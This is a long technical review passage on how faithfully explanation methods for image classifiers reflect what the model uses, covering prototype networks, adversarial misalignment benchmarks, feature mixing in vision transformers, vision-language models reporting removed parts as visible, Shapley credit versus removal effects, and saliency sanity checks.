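ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its similarity although its box was untouched. The average location change of 24% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that most boxes shifted slightly or that a few moved to another part of the bird.

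When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on VGG16 instead of ResNet-34, its activation change fell from 23.7% to 7.0% and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.2. They think this is because each VGG16 feature depends on a smaller area of the image. TesNet remained about as robust when they retrained it without its special training terms, so they suspect that its similarity measure makes it robust.

### What an adversarial change can show

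A successful attack proves that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but not that they normally do. A faint pattern in the sky might lower a wing's similarity to the prototype even though no ordinary sky would. AIM's adversarial fill has the same weakness. A failed attack doesn't prove that the box contains all the pixels that affect the match, because 40 steps may not find the most damaging change.

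*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) replaces the attack with random noise around the box. It also locates the box by tracing the similarity back through the network to the pixels instead of stretching the map. The noise isn't designed to exploit the network's weaknesses, but it is faint enough to leave the rest of the bird recognisable. A wing prototype that depended on the head could still respond to the head through the noise, so a small change under this test is weak evidence that the box contains everything the prototype depends on.

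Tomczyk and colleagues' recomputation test avoids both problems because it removes the part itself. Existing part- and prototype-based models kept most of their evidence in that test, which suggests that they depend on other regions even without adversarial attacks.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to correct the misalignment through training. They passed each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. Together, these changes reduced ProtoPNet's activation change on CUB to 1.7% and its location change to 8.5%, with no loss of accuracy on intact images.

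The random rectangles alone brought the activation change on CUB down to 5.0%. On a collection of car photographs, ProtoPNet's activation change stayed at about 28% with the rectangles alone and fell only when the researchers added the penalty. The penalty trains the model on almost the same comparison that the benchmark makes, so a test with a different kind of edit would give better evidence that the boxes have become reliable.

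### Does a prototype keep to one part?

An explanation that matches a beak prototype to a tail is confusing, even if its box contains all the relevant pixels. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches from ProtoPNet on FunnyBirds, and only 510 touched the same bird part as their prototype.

ProtoPNet's other FunnyBirds results were also poor. Its contrastivity was weak, so its explanations did not reliably pick out the parts that belonged to the species in question. Its correctness of 0.24 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52. Removing the parts it rated as more important therefore tended to have less effect, and a random ranking would have done better.

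Some of this may come from the rules for turning prototype matches into part importances. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) say that later researchers modified these rules for prototype models, and they follow a similar approach themselves. Their results for newer models are therefore not strictly comparable with ProtoPNet's 0.24.

Since at least 2021, researchers have questioned whether prototypes match what people see. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that adversarial changes and compression artefacts could disrupt ProtoPNet's matches, so two images that look alike to a person can be far apart in the network's features. According to Schlinge and colleagues, Hoffmann's team wanted to raise awareness of these problems, not to dispute the whole approach.

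In 2023 Huang's group proposed two scores for CUB. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same part in different images, and stability measures whether it still matches the same part after noise is added to an image. On CUB, both scores rely on a fixed-size box around each part's keypoint. Turbé and colleagues adapted them to FunnyBirds, which has exact part outlines.

Neither score measures whether the model uses the part. A prototype could point to the beak in every image, with or without noise, even though its similarity value depended on the wing.

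### Prototypes on foundation models

Turbé and colleagues built a prototype classifier, ProtoFM, on DINOv2, a visual foundation model (a large network trained on a vast image collection for use in many tasks). They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only about a million additional parameters. They expected DINOv2's features to suit prototypes because its training includes objectives for individual patches, which should make the features more local.

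ProtoFM assigns each patch to prototypes by degrees. A prototype's contribution to a class is its strength in the image multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. For the FunnyBirds test, Turbé and colleagues spread this contribution over the patches assigned to the prototype, so that the importances add up to the class score. They compared ProtoFM with three earlier models:

| Model | Correctness | Contrastivity | Consistency | Stability | Prototypes per prediction |
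|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 6 |

PIP-Net's prototypes were perfectly consistent and stable, but its contrastivity was zero. ProtoViT, based on a vision transformer, had the highest correctness but zero consistency. A prototype can therefore be easy to name without showing how the classes differ, and a model's part importances can be fairly accurate even when its prototypes have no clear meaning. Stability was at least 0.98 for every model, so it barely distinguishes them.

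PIP-Net scores zero, far below the random level of 0.5, but this test counts ties as failures. PIP-Net uses only about two prototypes per prediction, so it may often give no importance to any of the parts being compared, which would produce a tie.

Turbé and colleagues report an overall score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and say it beats all 24 combinations in the original FunnyBirds study. But that score is an average that includes classification accuracy and background independence. The average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity alone is 0.88, slightly below BagNet's 0.90. ProtoFM's correctness of 0.72 is equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.44, so ProtoFM often ranks parts in the wrong order.

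Explanations usually display three or four prototypes, which often account for less than half of the class score. Turbé and colleagues recommend stating this share next to the explanation. Otherwise, a user might see four accurate boxes and not know that hundreds of other prototypes contributed to the score.

PIP-Net's prototypes are perfectly consistent on artificial birds, but not always on photographs. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) shows PIP-Net prototypes that mix different features, such as throats and heads of different colours. Its method copies such a prototype, sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups and trains each copy on one group. This can make the prototypes easier to name, but it doesn't restrict which pixels influence them.

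### ProtoQuant

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) also keep the underlying network fixed in *ProtoQuant*. They learn a set of prototypes, called a codebook, by moving each prototype towards the image features closest to it. A new classification layer then predicts the class from how strongly each prototype is present. They ran the misalignment benchmark on two versions of ProtoQuant and compared the results with those of other models, including two based on vision transformers.

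| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, convolutional network | 11.72% | 6.80% | 0.34 | 1.73 points |
| ProtoQuant, vision transformer | 20.30% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 0.35 points |
| ProtoViT | 21.68% | 2.92% | 1.28 | 2.60 points |
| InfoDisent | 0.37% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 16.45 points |

ProtoQuant's small accuracy losses are encouraging, but they may be partly due to the underlying network. The convolutional version uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network than the ResNet-34 in Sacha and colleagues' main tests. Its activation change of 6.80% is close to the 7.0% for ProtoPNet on VGG16 without any special training.

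The very low activation change on the transformer is also hard to compare with ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet's similarity is based on a distance, while ProtoQuant uses a softmax, which turns the similarities at each position into shares that add up to 1. These shares can saturate near 0 or 1, which leaves the attack with only a weak gradient to follow.

The attack hardly changed the location or similarity of InfoDisent's best prototype match, but the model's accuracy fell by 16.45 points. A user who saw only that match would have had no sign that the prediction had become unreliable.

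ProtoQuant's location change of 20.30% on the transformer is a remaining weakness. Janusz and colleagues blame inaccurate methods of visualising prototypes. That may be correct, but the visualisation is the part of the explanation that the user sees, and the benchmark was designed to test its accuracy.

ProtoQuant scored 0.73 overall on FunnyBirds, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. But its prototypes are not much easier to name than ProtoPNet's. Janusz and colleagues took the ten best-matching CUB patches for each prototype and calculated the share that showed the same part. The average was 0.47 for ProtoQuant and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net had reached 0.93 with a 28-by-28 grid, but only 0.34 when they gave it the usual 7-by-7 grid and kept most of its network fixed.

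## Why can evidence for a part remain after the part is removed?

A concept score or prototype match for a wing can stay high after a tester removes the wing, for two reasons. First, parts can be correlated. If birds with red wings usually have red crests, a model can infer the wing's colour from the crest. Second, each layer of the network combines information from different positions, so after several layers the features at the head's position may also describe the wing.

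After a part's pixels are cleanly removed, only the part's correlation with the rest of the image can provide evidence for it. If the wing is removed before the network runs, the network has no information about the wing to mix into other features, apart from traces such as the outline of the fill. Mixing is a problem when a model or a tester treats the features at the wing's position as a description of the wing. It can also make correlation harder to spot, because features at the covered wing's position may still carry information about the crest, and a wing prototype could match them.

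### Masking late and masking early

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured intra-object leakage, their term for the mixing of features between parts of the same object. They automatically divided each pictured object into parts, then used nine pretrained vision transformers to compute features for every part in two ways.

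In late masking, the network processes the whole image, and the tester then averages the final tokens inside the part's mask. Many concept and prototype models also select a part only at this late stage. In early masking, the tester restricts the network's attention in every layer, so that a part's tokens exchange information only with each other and with their own copy of the class token. The class token is an extra token that summarizes the image. The wing's features then depend only on the pixels inside the wing's mask.

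For each part, Aniraj and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict all the attributes from that part's features. One classifier therefore had to predict the colour of the wing from the head. The part specificity of a part g compares the right features with the wrong ones:

PS_g = mAP for g's attributes from g's own features − average mAP for the same attributes from other parts' features

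Mean average precision (mAP) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks images with an attribute above images without it. If wing features predict wing attributes with an mAP of 0.40 and other parts' features reach 0.38, the wing's specificity is 0.02. The overall score is the average over parts.

With late masking of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision transformer, the head's features predicted wing attributes almost as well as the wing's own features did, and vice versa. This low specificity could come from mixing between the features or from a correlation between the colours of a bird's head and wing. Early masking prevents mixing, so the difference between early-masking and late-masking results shows how much mixing contributes.

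The next table gives part specificity on CUB and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with attributes such as "wearing hat" and "smiling". SelfPatch and SAM have no class token, so Aniraj and colleagues could not test them with early masking.

| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
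| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

Early masking raised specificity for all seven networks that allow the comparison. On average, it doubled on CUB, from 0.027 to 0.056, and rose about sevenfold on CelebA, from 0.036 to 0.260. Aniraj and colleagues describe the increases as roughly threefold and tenfold, somewhat more than their figures support. The last four networks in the table come from work on keeping features local. SelfPatch had the highest late-masking score on CUB and SAM the highest on CelebA, but SAM's 0.094 is still far below the early-masking average of 0.260.

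The effect of mixing is clearest in the face images. A hat is a poor predictor of a smile, so the wrong part becomes much less useful once the features can't mix. On CUB, specificity stays low even with early masking, and correlation between parts is the more likely explanation. This fits the evidence that concept scores on CUB often depend on the bird's head. CUB's attributes are also hard to predict from any features, which limits how much more useful the right part can be than the wrong one.

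A linear classifier shows what information a part's features contain, but a model built on those features doesn't necessarily use all of that information. Early masking also makes the network process isolated parts, which it never did in pretraining. This could make all the features worse, but it would not obviously favour the right part over the others.

### Chest X-rays

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to a fixed part, but a disease may appear in different places. For the chest X-rays in the CheXpert collection, Aniraj and colleagues therefore used another measure, most predictive part overlap. For each finding, such as fluid around the lungs, they took the part whose features gave the highest score. They counted how often this part overlapped the region radiologists outlined, using only images that show the finding.

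The overlap score for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, rose from 0.53 with late masking to 0.62 with early masking. DINOv3's score rose from 0.49 to 0.57. The change varied a lot between findings. RAD-DINO's score rose from 0.40 to 0.90 for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for lung lesions.

This score is lenient because a single shared pixel counts as overlap. It also favours large parts, which are more likely to touch the outlined region by chance.

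### A second network that processes parts separately

Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first transformer processes the whole image and divides the object into parts. The second processes these parts with early masking and predicts the attributes from each part separately. The final score for an attribute is a weighted sum of the parts' scores, with the most weight on the highest score.

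Strict masks make the first stage hard to train because the second stage provides no training signal for expanding a mask to include pixels outside it. Aniraj and colleagues therefore use strict masks to compute predictions and softer ones to compute gradients. Part specificity with this combination was 0.056 on CUB and 0.167 on CelebA, compared with 0.035 and 0.017 for a one-stage model.

On the X-rays, the overlap score rose from 0.58 to 0.76, but isolating the parts can't fully explain the increase. A version that used strict masks throughout isolated the parts just as well but scored 0.56, slightly below the one-stage model. Aniraj and colleagues report that the version scoring 0.76 found larger parts covering both lungs, while the others often covered only the left lung, and larger parts overlap the outlined regions more easily.

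The second network raises the computation from 17.21 to 37.82 billion operations per image and cuts the speed from 310 to 143 images per second. It also affects accuracy, which the table gives as mAP for the first two collections and as AUROC for the X-rays. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than one without it. All values in the table are percentages.

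| Collection | One-stage model | Second stage alone | Both stages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 34.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| CelebA | 72.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| CheXpert | 87.6 | 81.0 | 88.4 |

Adding the scores of both stages gives the best accuracy, but the sum is no longer guaranteed to depend on the right part, because the first stage's scores come from mixed features. On CelebA, a user who wants that guarantee has to accept an accuracy of 63.5 instead of 73.9. Users therefore still face a trade-off, although Aniraj and colleagues conclude that they need not choose between accuracy and interpretability.

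Isolating the parts also does not prevent the model from using correlations between them. If the model predicts the wing's colour more confidently from the head than from the wing, the weighted sum will rely mostly on the head, and the score may remain high after the wing is removed. The first stage also draws the masks after processing the whole image, so a mask's shape could carry some information about other parts.

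### How information reaches other positions

Attention lets tokens exchange information directly, but they can also do so through the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) studied this second route in a large version of DINOv2, using 100 photographs. In such networks, some plain background patches end up with unusually large feature vectors that describe the whole image instead of the patch.

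Ma and colleagues found that these patches first attended unusually strongly to the class token, with a peak at layer 15. Their vectors began to grow sharply around layer 17, and the class token started to draw heavily on them a little later. To test whether attention to the class token caused the growth, Ma and colleagues blocked that attention in every layer. The average length of the abnormal vectors fell from 523 to 124, while the average for patches showing the main objects fell only from 57 to 51.

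The abnormal vectors were still more than twice as long as those of ordinary background patches, so the route through the class token probably isn't the only cause. The experiment also studied background patches and did not measure leakage between parts of one object. With the class token blocked, information could still pass directly from the head's tokens to the wing's. Early masking closes both routes, because each part has a separate class token.

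### Replacing a cue's internal states

Wang and Lu traced the effect of mixing on the class score, layer by layer. They ran a classifier on an image and on a matched image without some cue, and saved the internal states from both runs. At one layer, they replaced the states at the cue's position in the first run with those from the second, then let the remaining layers finish the calculation:

h̃ = (1 − M) × h⁺ + M × h⁻

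Here h⁺ is the layer's state with the cue, h⁻ is its state without the cue, and M is 1 at the cue's position and 0 elsewhere. Wang and Lu repeated this separately at 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in a ViT-B/16. They used two measures. The first, locality, is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's own position:

L = sum of ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ over the cue's position ÷ sum of ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ over all positions

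The second, withdrawability, is the share of the removal effect that the replacement reproduces:

W = (z_c(x) − z_c after replacement) ÷ (z_c(x) − z_c(x without q))

Suppose the class score is 9 with the cue and 6 without it, so the cue adds 3 points. If replacing the states at the cue's original position in an early layer lowers the score to 6.3, the replacement removes 2.7 of those 3 points, and withdrawability is 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 8.7, withdrawability is 0.1. Wang and Lu call it lock-in when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

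The main test images came from two artificial collections. Waterbirds has birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the background is the cue. UrbanCars shows cars with a background and an additional object, each of which can be the cue. In the table, the third column covers only cases where both measures showed a lasting fall. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last.

| Images | Network | Locality fell before lock-in | Cases with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
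|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The cue's effect usually spread to other positions while the tester could still undo it by replacing the states at the original position. Somewhat past the middle of the network, replacing those states stopped making much difference.

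Wang and Lu analysed only pairs in which removing the cue's pixels lowered the class score by at least 0.5, about half of the pairs that had passed their quality checks. Removing the pixels therefore changed the output in every pair they analysed. The cue's influence persists in a different case, when the network has already processed the cue and the tester then replaces the internal states at its position.

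Some of this pattern is unavoidable for the transformer, because a standard ViT-B/16 predicts the class from the class token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. Withdrawability therefore has to be zero after the last layer, but it is informative that it falls sharply so much earlier. The ResNet-50 is a stronger test, because it averages the features at all positions before a linear layer computes the class scores. Withdrawability at its last layer is exactly the share of the removal effect that passes through the cue's own position. When this share is low on Waterbirds, most of the background's effect on the score passes through the features at the bird's position.

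The depth of lock-in also depends on the test's settings. Larger masks delayed lock-in but did not eliminate it. With a different replacement background, the depths for the same images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original depths. Replacing states at random positions did not produce the same pattern. None of the cues was a part of the classified object, so we don't yet know whether a beak's influence spreads at a similar depth.

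Wang and Lu also tried to erase the cue from the features at its position, using a method called LEACE. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the cue from the network's late features fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, about the level of guessing. But the class probabilities still differed from those of the cue-free image by an average of 28% of the original difference. Damage from the erasure may explain some of that, but failure to detect a part in the features is weak evidence that the part no longer matters.

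### Deleting pixels and deleting features

Deleting a part's pixels and deleting the features at its position are different tests. Suppose a cardinal's beak adds 3 to the class score, and by the tenth layer 2.5 of this passes through the features at the eyes and throat. Deleting the beak's pixels lowers the score by 3, but deleting the tenth layer's features at the beak's position lowers it by only 0.5. Both results are correct, but the first measures how much the prediction depends on the beak, while the second measures how much it depends on what the tenth layer stores at the beak's position.

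The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. A patch of plain sky may contribute nothing to the classification, so replacing it with another patch of sky doesn't change the score. But if the network uses that position to store information about the whole image, as in the patches that Ma and colleagues studied, deleting the late features there could change the score considerably.

The choice between deleting pixels and deleting features matters most for models that compute their explanation from late features. If a prototype model compares a wing prototype with the features at the wing's position, deleting those features automatically removes the match. The explanation would pass this test even if the features mostly described the head. Deleting the wing's pixels tests whether the match comes from the wing itself. Dropping a transformer's tokens before the first layer also tests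 this, because the tokens have not yet exchanged information.

### Models that report a missing part as visible

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can make a related mistake even when their input never contained the part's pixels. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 452 pairs of photographs, each made up of an original and a copy with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

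This test checks statements about which parts are visible, not explanations of a classification. A model's description might wrongly include a handlebar even though the model recognised the bicycle by its wheels. But the test does show whether the description is based on the image or on what such objects usually look like.

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues asked nine models the question. On the edited photographs, the models correctly answered "not visible" between 39.6% of the time (Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro) and 70.1% (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five models were below 50%. On the originals, the models were right 94 to 100% of the time, so they could generally find the part when it was there. On 73 of the edited photographs, all nine models were wrong.

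An editing tool can paint a part back in, so three people who did not know which photographs had been edited also judged whether the part was visible. They answered correctly for 97.6% of the edited images. This figure somewhat overstates human accuracy, because Luo and colleagues redid any edit in which at least two of the three had reported seeing the part.

The wording of the question doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the missing one, the models ranked in the same order. They also gave each model, after it had answered, a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part, and asked it to reconsider. The share of correct answers rose by 6 to 30 percentage points, but 44 to 85% of each model's initial errors remained.

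Since the missing part was never in the input, its features can't have spread through the network. The models most likely infer the part from the rest of the object, as a concept model may infer a hidden tail. The network could fail to detect that the part is missing, or it could detect this and still give its usual output.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the internal states of a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, register that a part is missing. From the second layer on, a linear classifier trained on those states distinguished edited photographs from originals with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance). When the model had to answer immediately, the probability it assigned to "not visible" separated them less well, with an AUROC of 0.82. When it reasoned first, it answered correctly on only 29.4% of the edited photographs.

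These results could mean that the model detects that the part is missing but loses the information before it answers, or that the linear classifier detects traces of the editing. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because, in a further check on the image tokens, a classifier did as well with a region far from the missing part (0.734) as with the place where the part had been (0.727).

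## When does a correct explanation fail, or a wrong one pass?

A correct explanation can disagree with the removal effects when parts act jointly, because dividing the class score among the parts differs from measuring what happens when one part is removed. A wrong explanation can pass if it responds to the edit instead of the classifier, or if researchers trained it on the test.

### Parts that act jointly

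Suppose a classifier gives "cardinal" a class score of 4 if it finds a red crest, a red wing, or both, and 0 otherwise. In an image with both parts, removing either one alone leaves the score at 4. Both removal effects are therefore zero, even though the whole score comes from these two parts. A fair division would credit each part with 2. Now suppose a second classifier gives a score of 4 only if it finds both parts, and 0 otherwise. Removing either part lowers the score by 4, so the two effects add up to 8, twice the score. A fair division would again credit each part with 2.

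For the general case, we can write the class score as a sum of own terms and pair terms:

z_c = Σ z_u + Σ z_uv

Here z_u is what part u adds by itself, and z_uv is what parts u and v add, or take away, only when both are present. Removing u eliminates its own term and every pair term that includes it:

removal effect of u = z_u + Σ z_uv over all other parts v

If the credits are to add up to the class score, each pair term can count only once. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, splits each such term equally among its members. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises the equal split and proposes another, so this is only one idea of fairness, but it is the most common:

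shared credit of u = z_u + ½ Σ z_uv over all other parts v

The two quantities differ by half of the part's pair terms. The table shows four classifiers with two parts each, all with a class score of 4.

| How the parts work | Own terms | Pair term | Credit per part | Removal effect per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 and 4 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Separately | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Partly together | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
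| Both are necessary | 0 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The credits are the same in every row, so they can't tell a user what removing a part will do.

The gap between credits and removal effects can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a beak adds 3 to the score by itself, a wing and a tail add 1 each, and the wing and tail add another 3 when both are present. The credits are 3 for the beak and 2.5 each for the wing and tail, but the removal effects are 3, 4 and 4. The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, even though the credits divide the score correctly.

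A tester can detect such cases by removing two parts at once. If Δ_uv is the effect of removing both, then

z_uv = Δ_u + Δ_v − Δ_uv

When either part alone is enough, the formula gives 0 + 0 − 4 = −4. It assumes that no more than two parts act jointly. If any one of three parts is enough, removing two of them still changes nothing, and the tester finds the redundancy only by removing all three. A FunnyBirds bird has five parts, so there are only 31 possible removals and a tester can try them all.

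You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, the paper that introduced the SOP classifier, measure how badly one credit per part fits such joint effects. For a set of features S, they define

insertion error = |f(S) − f(nothing) − sum of the credits inside S|

and add up the errors over all possible sets. For the classifier that needs both crest and wing, credits of 2 and 2 give errors of 2 for the crest alone, 2 for the wing alone and 0 for both, a total of 4. Credits of 0 and 0 also give a total of 4, and no other choice does better. But a single credit of 4 for the pair has no error at all.

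You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for functions that multiply many features together. In their calculations, the bound grew exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that an error-free explanation of a function with m such products needs at most m groups of features.

The theorem shows that suitable groups exist, but a trained model may not find them. On bird photographs, Tomczyk and colleagues found that two of SOP's groups shared, on average, 97% of the area they covered together. Removing one group therefore removes most of the others too, which may be why SOP's credits barely predicted its removal effects.

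### Credit and removal in isolated part graphs

In November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier that explicitly calculates own terms and pair terms for up to six parts per image. The credit it reports for a part is that part's own term plus half of each pair term that includes the part.

The removal effect has one more ingredient, because the model averages over the pairs. An image with six parts has 15 pairs. Removing a part eliminates five of them, and the model multiplies the other ten by 15/10. If E is the number of pairs before the removal and E′ the number after it,

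Δ_u = z_u + Σ (pair terms with u) − (E/E′ − 1) × Σ (pair terms without u)

For each of 500 CUB test images, Tomczyk and colleagues removed each part in turn, reran the model, and compared the change in the class score with three predictions from the explanation.

| Prediction | Rank correlation with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| Own term plus half of the pair terms (credit) | 0.93 |
| Own term plus all of the pair terms | 0.97 |
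| The full formula, with rescaling | 0.9999 |

The full formula was never off by more than 0.015, while the average effect was 2.7. This match confirms that the program implements the algebra correctly, but the formula would hold for any model built this way. The 0.93 is more informative because it shows that splitting the pair terms equally does little harm to the ranking in this model. In a model with larger or more uneven pair terms, an equal split could do much more harm.

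These removals deleted a part's tokens. When Tomczyk and colleagues instead painted over the part's pixels in 200 images, the correlation between the credits and the effects was 0.90, because the model still processed the paint as if it were the part. The correlation was only 0.31 for a version of the model with ordinary attention between the parts. Results were similar on aircraft, cars and a collection of everyday objects, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the model that isolates the parts and 0.27 to 0.60 for the version with ordinary attention.

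The bird images also show how redundant a bird's parts can be. Across 60 correctly classified photographs, removing a single part changed the predicted species in only 2% of cases. Replacing it with the same part from a bird of the second most likely species changed the prediction to that species in 14%. Replacing a part with one that points to another species can therefore reveal an influence that removal misses.

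### A heatmap that copies brightness

A method could ignore the classifier and give every pixel an importance equal to its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The table shows this method applied to the imaginary cardinal from the beginning. The tester removes parts by painting them black.

| Part | Pixels | Average brightness | Importance | After painting it black | After a control mask elsewhere | Removal effect |
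|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 3.0 |
| Wing | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Tail | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

In a recomputation test, this heatmap looks perfect for the beak and the wing. Masking either part lowers the class score and reduces that part's importance to zero, while a control mask elsewhere leaves its importance unchanged, so the specificity contrast is as large as possible. The control mask doesn't expose the heatmap's direct dependence on the fill because it only controls for damage elsewhere in the image.

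Several checks can reveal the method's flaw. The simplest is to change the fill. If the tester paints the wing white, its importance rises from 100 to 200. The tester can also compare each part's importance with the effect of removing it. The tail has an importance of 60, but removing it doesn't change the class score, and the rank correlation over the three parts is −0.5. One image isn't enough for this check, because the largest and brightest parts may happen to be the ones that matter. Another check is to compare heatmaps for two classes. The method returns the same heatmap for "cardinal" and "tanager", so it would fail the contrastivity test in FunnyBirds.

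Input × gradient, a real method, has some of this fault because it also gives every black pixel a score of zero. Unlike the brightness copy, it uses the classifier, and a further check can show how much it depends on it.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down to the first. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same, as the brightness copy would, can't reflect what the trained network learned.

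Randomizing layers of Inception-v3 substantially changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It hardly changed those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, no matter how many layers were randomized. The heatmaps that hardly changed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and needs no classifier.

With input × gradient and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But the signs became scrambled, and the correlation between the signed heatmaps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. A person who looked only at the picture could miss the change in signs.

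In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing these checks is necessary but proves little. Grad-CAM passes, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues later showed that it highlights regions that can't affect the class score. A method that returned new random noise every time would also pass, because two noise images have a correlation of about zero.

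Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients. They also describe two other problems. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, so even a faithful heatmap may keep some of its structure. Rescaling the heatmaps or taking absolute values before the comparison can also change the result.

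One proposed remedy is to average each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image and to randomise the network's layers from the bottom up. For gradient methods, the averaged heatmaps were more similar before and after randomisation than single heatmaps were. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise had exaggerated the differences between methods only slightly.

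Their other remedy compares no pair of heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the values become once all the weights are random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) ÷ entropy before

Entropy is high when the heatmap's values are spread evenly over many levels. A rise in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The brightness copy would score exactly zero and pure noise about zero, so this version detects both. This relies on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered heatmap, which is plausible but not certain. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods, and none was consistently best.

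### Explanations that hide the answer in their choice of pixels

Some explanations consist of a few selected pixels or patches, and a common test is whether someone could predict the class from the selection. A wrong explanation can pass this test. Suppose it shows a patch of sky from the left of the picture whenever the classifier predicts "cat", and one from the right whenever it predicts "dog". Someone could then predict the class from the patch's position, even though the sky itself contains no information about the class.

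Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that networks trained to produce explanations can learn to encode the label in their choice of pixels. On handwritten digits, some selected a single black background pixel whose position predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. An explanation encodes if the method's choice of pixels carries information about the label beyond what the values of those pixels provide.

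One test of the definition of encoding uses images made of four patches. The two on the left have a colour, and each of the two on the right shows a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the top animal determines the label, and if it is red, the bottom animal does. A complete explanation has to show both the colour and the animal that determines the label. An explanation that shows only that animal is encoding, because the method used the colour to choose the animal and then left the colour out. This is harder to recognise as encoding because the animal is relevant to the label.

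Puli and colleagues scored five explanations in three ways. The ROAR score is the uncertainty about the label that remains after removing the selected patches, and is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) here. EVAL-X measures how well the selected values predict the label, ignoring the fact that they were selected. STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. Higher is better in each column.

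| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the right animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best suggests the predicted class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
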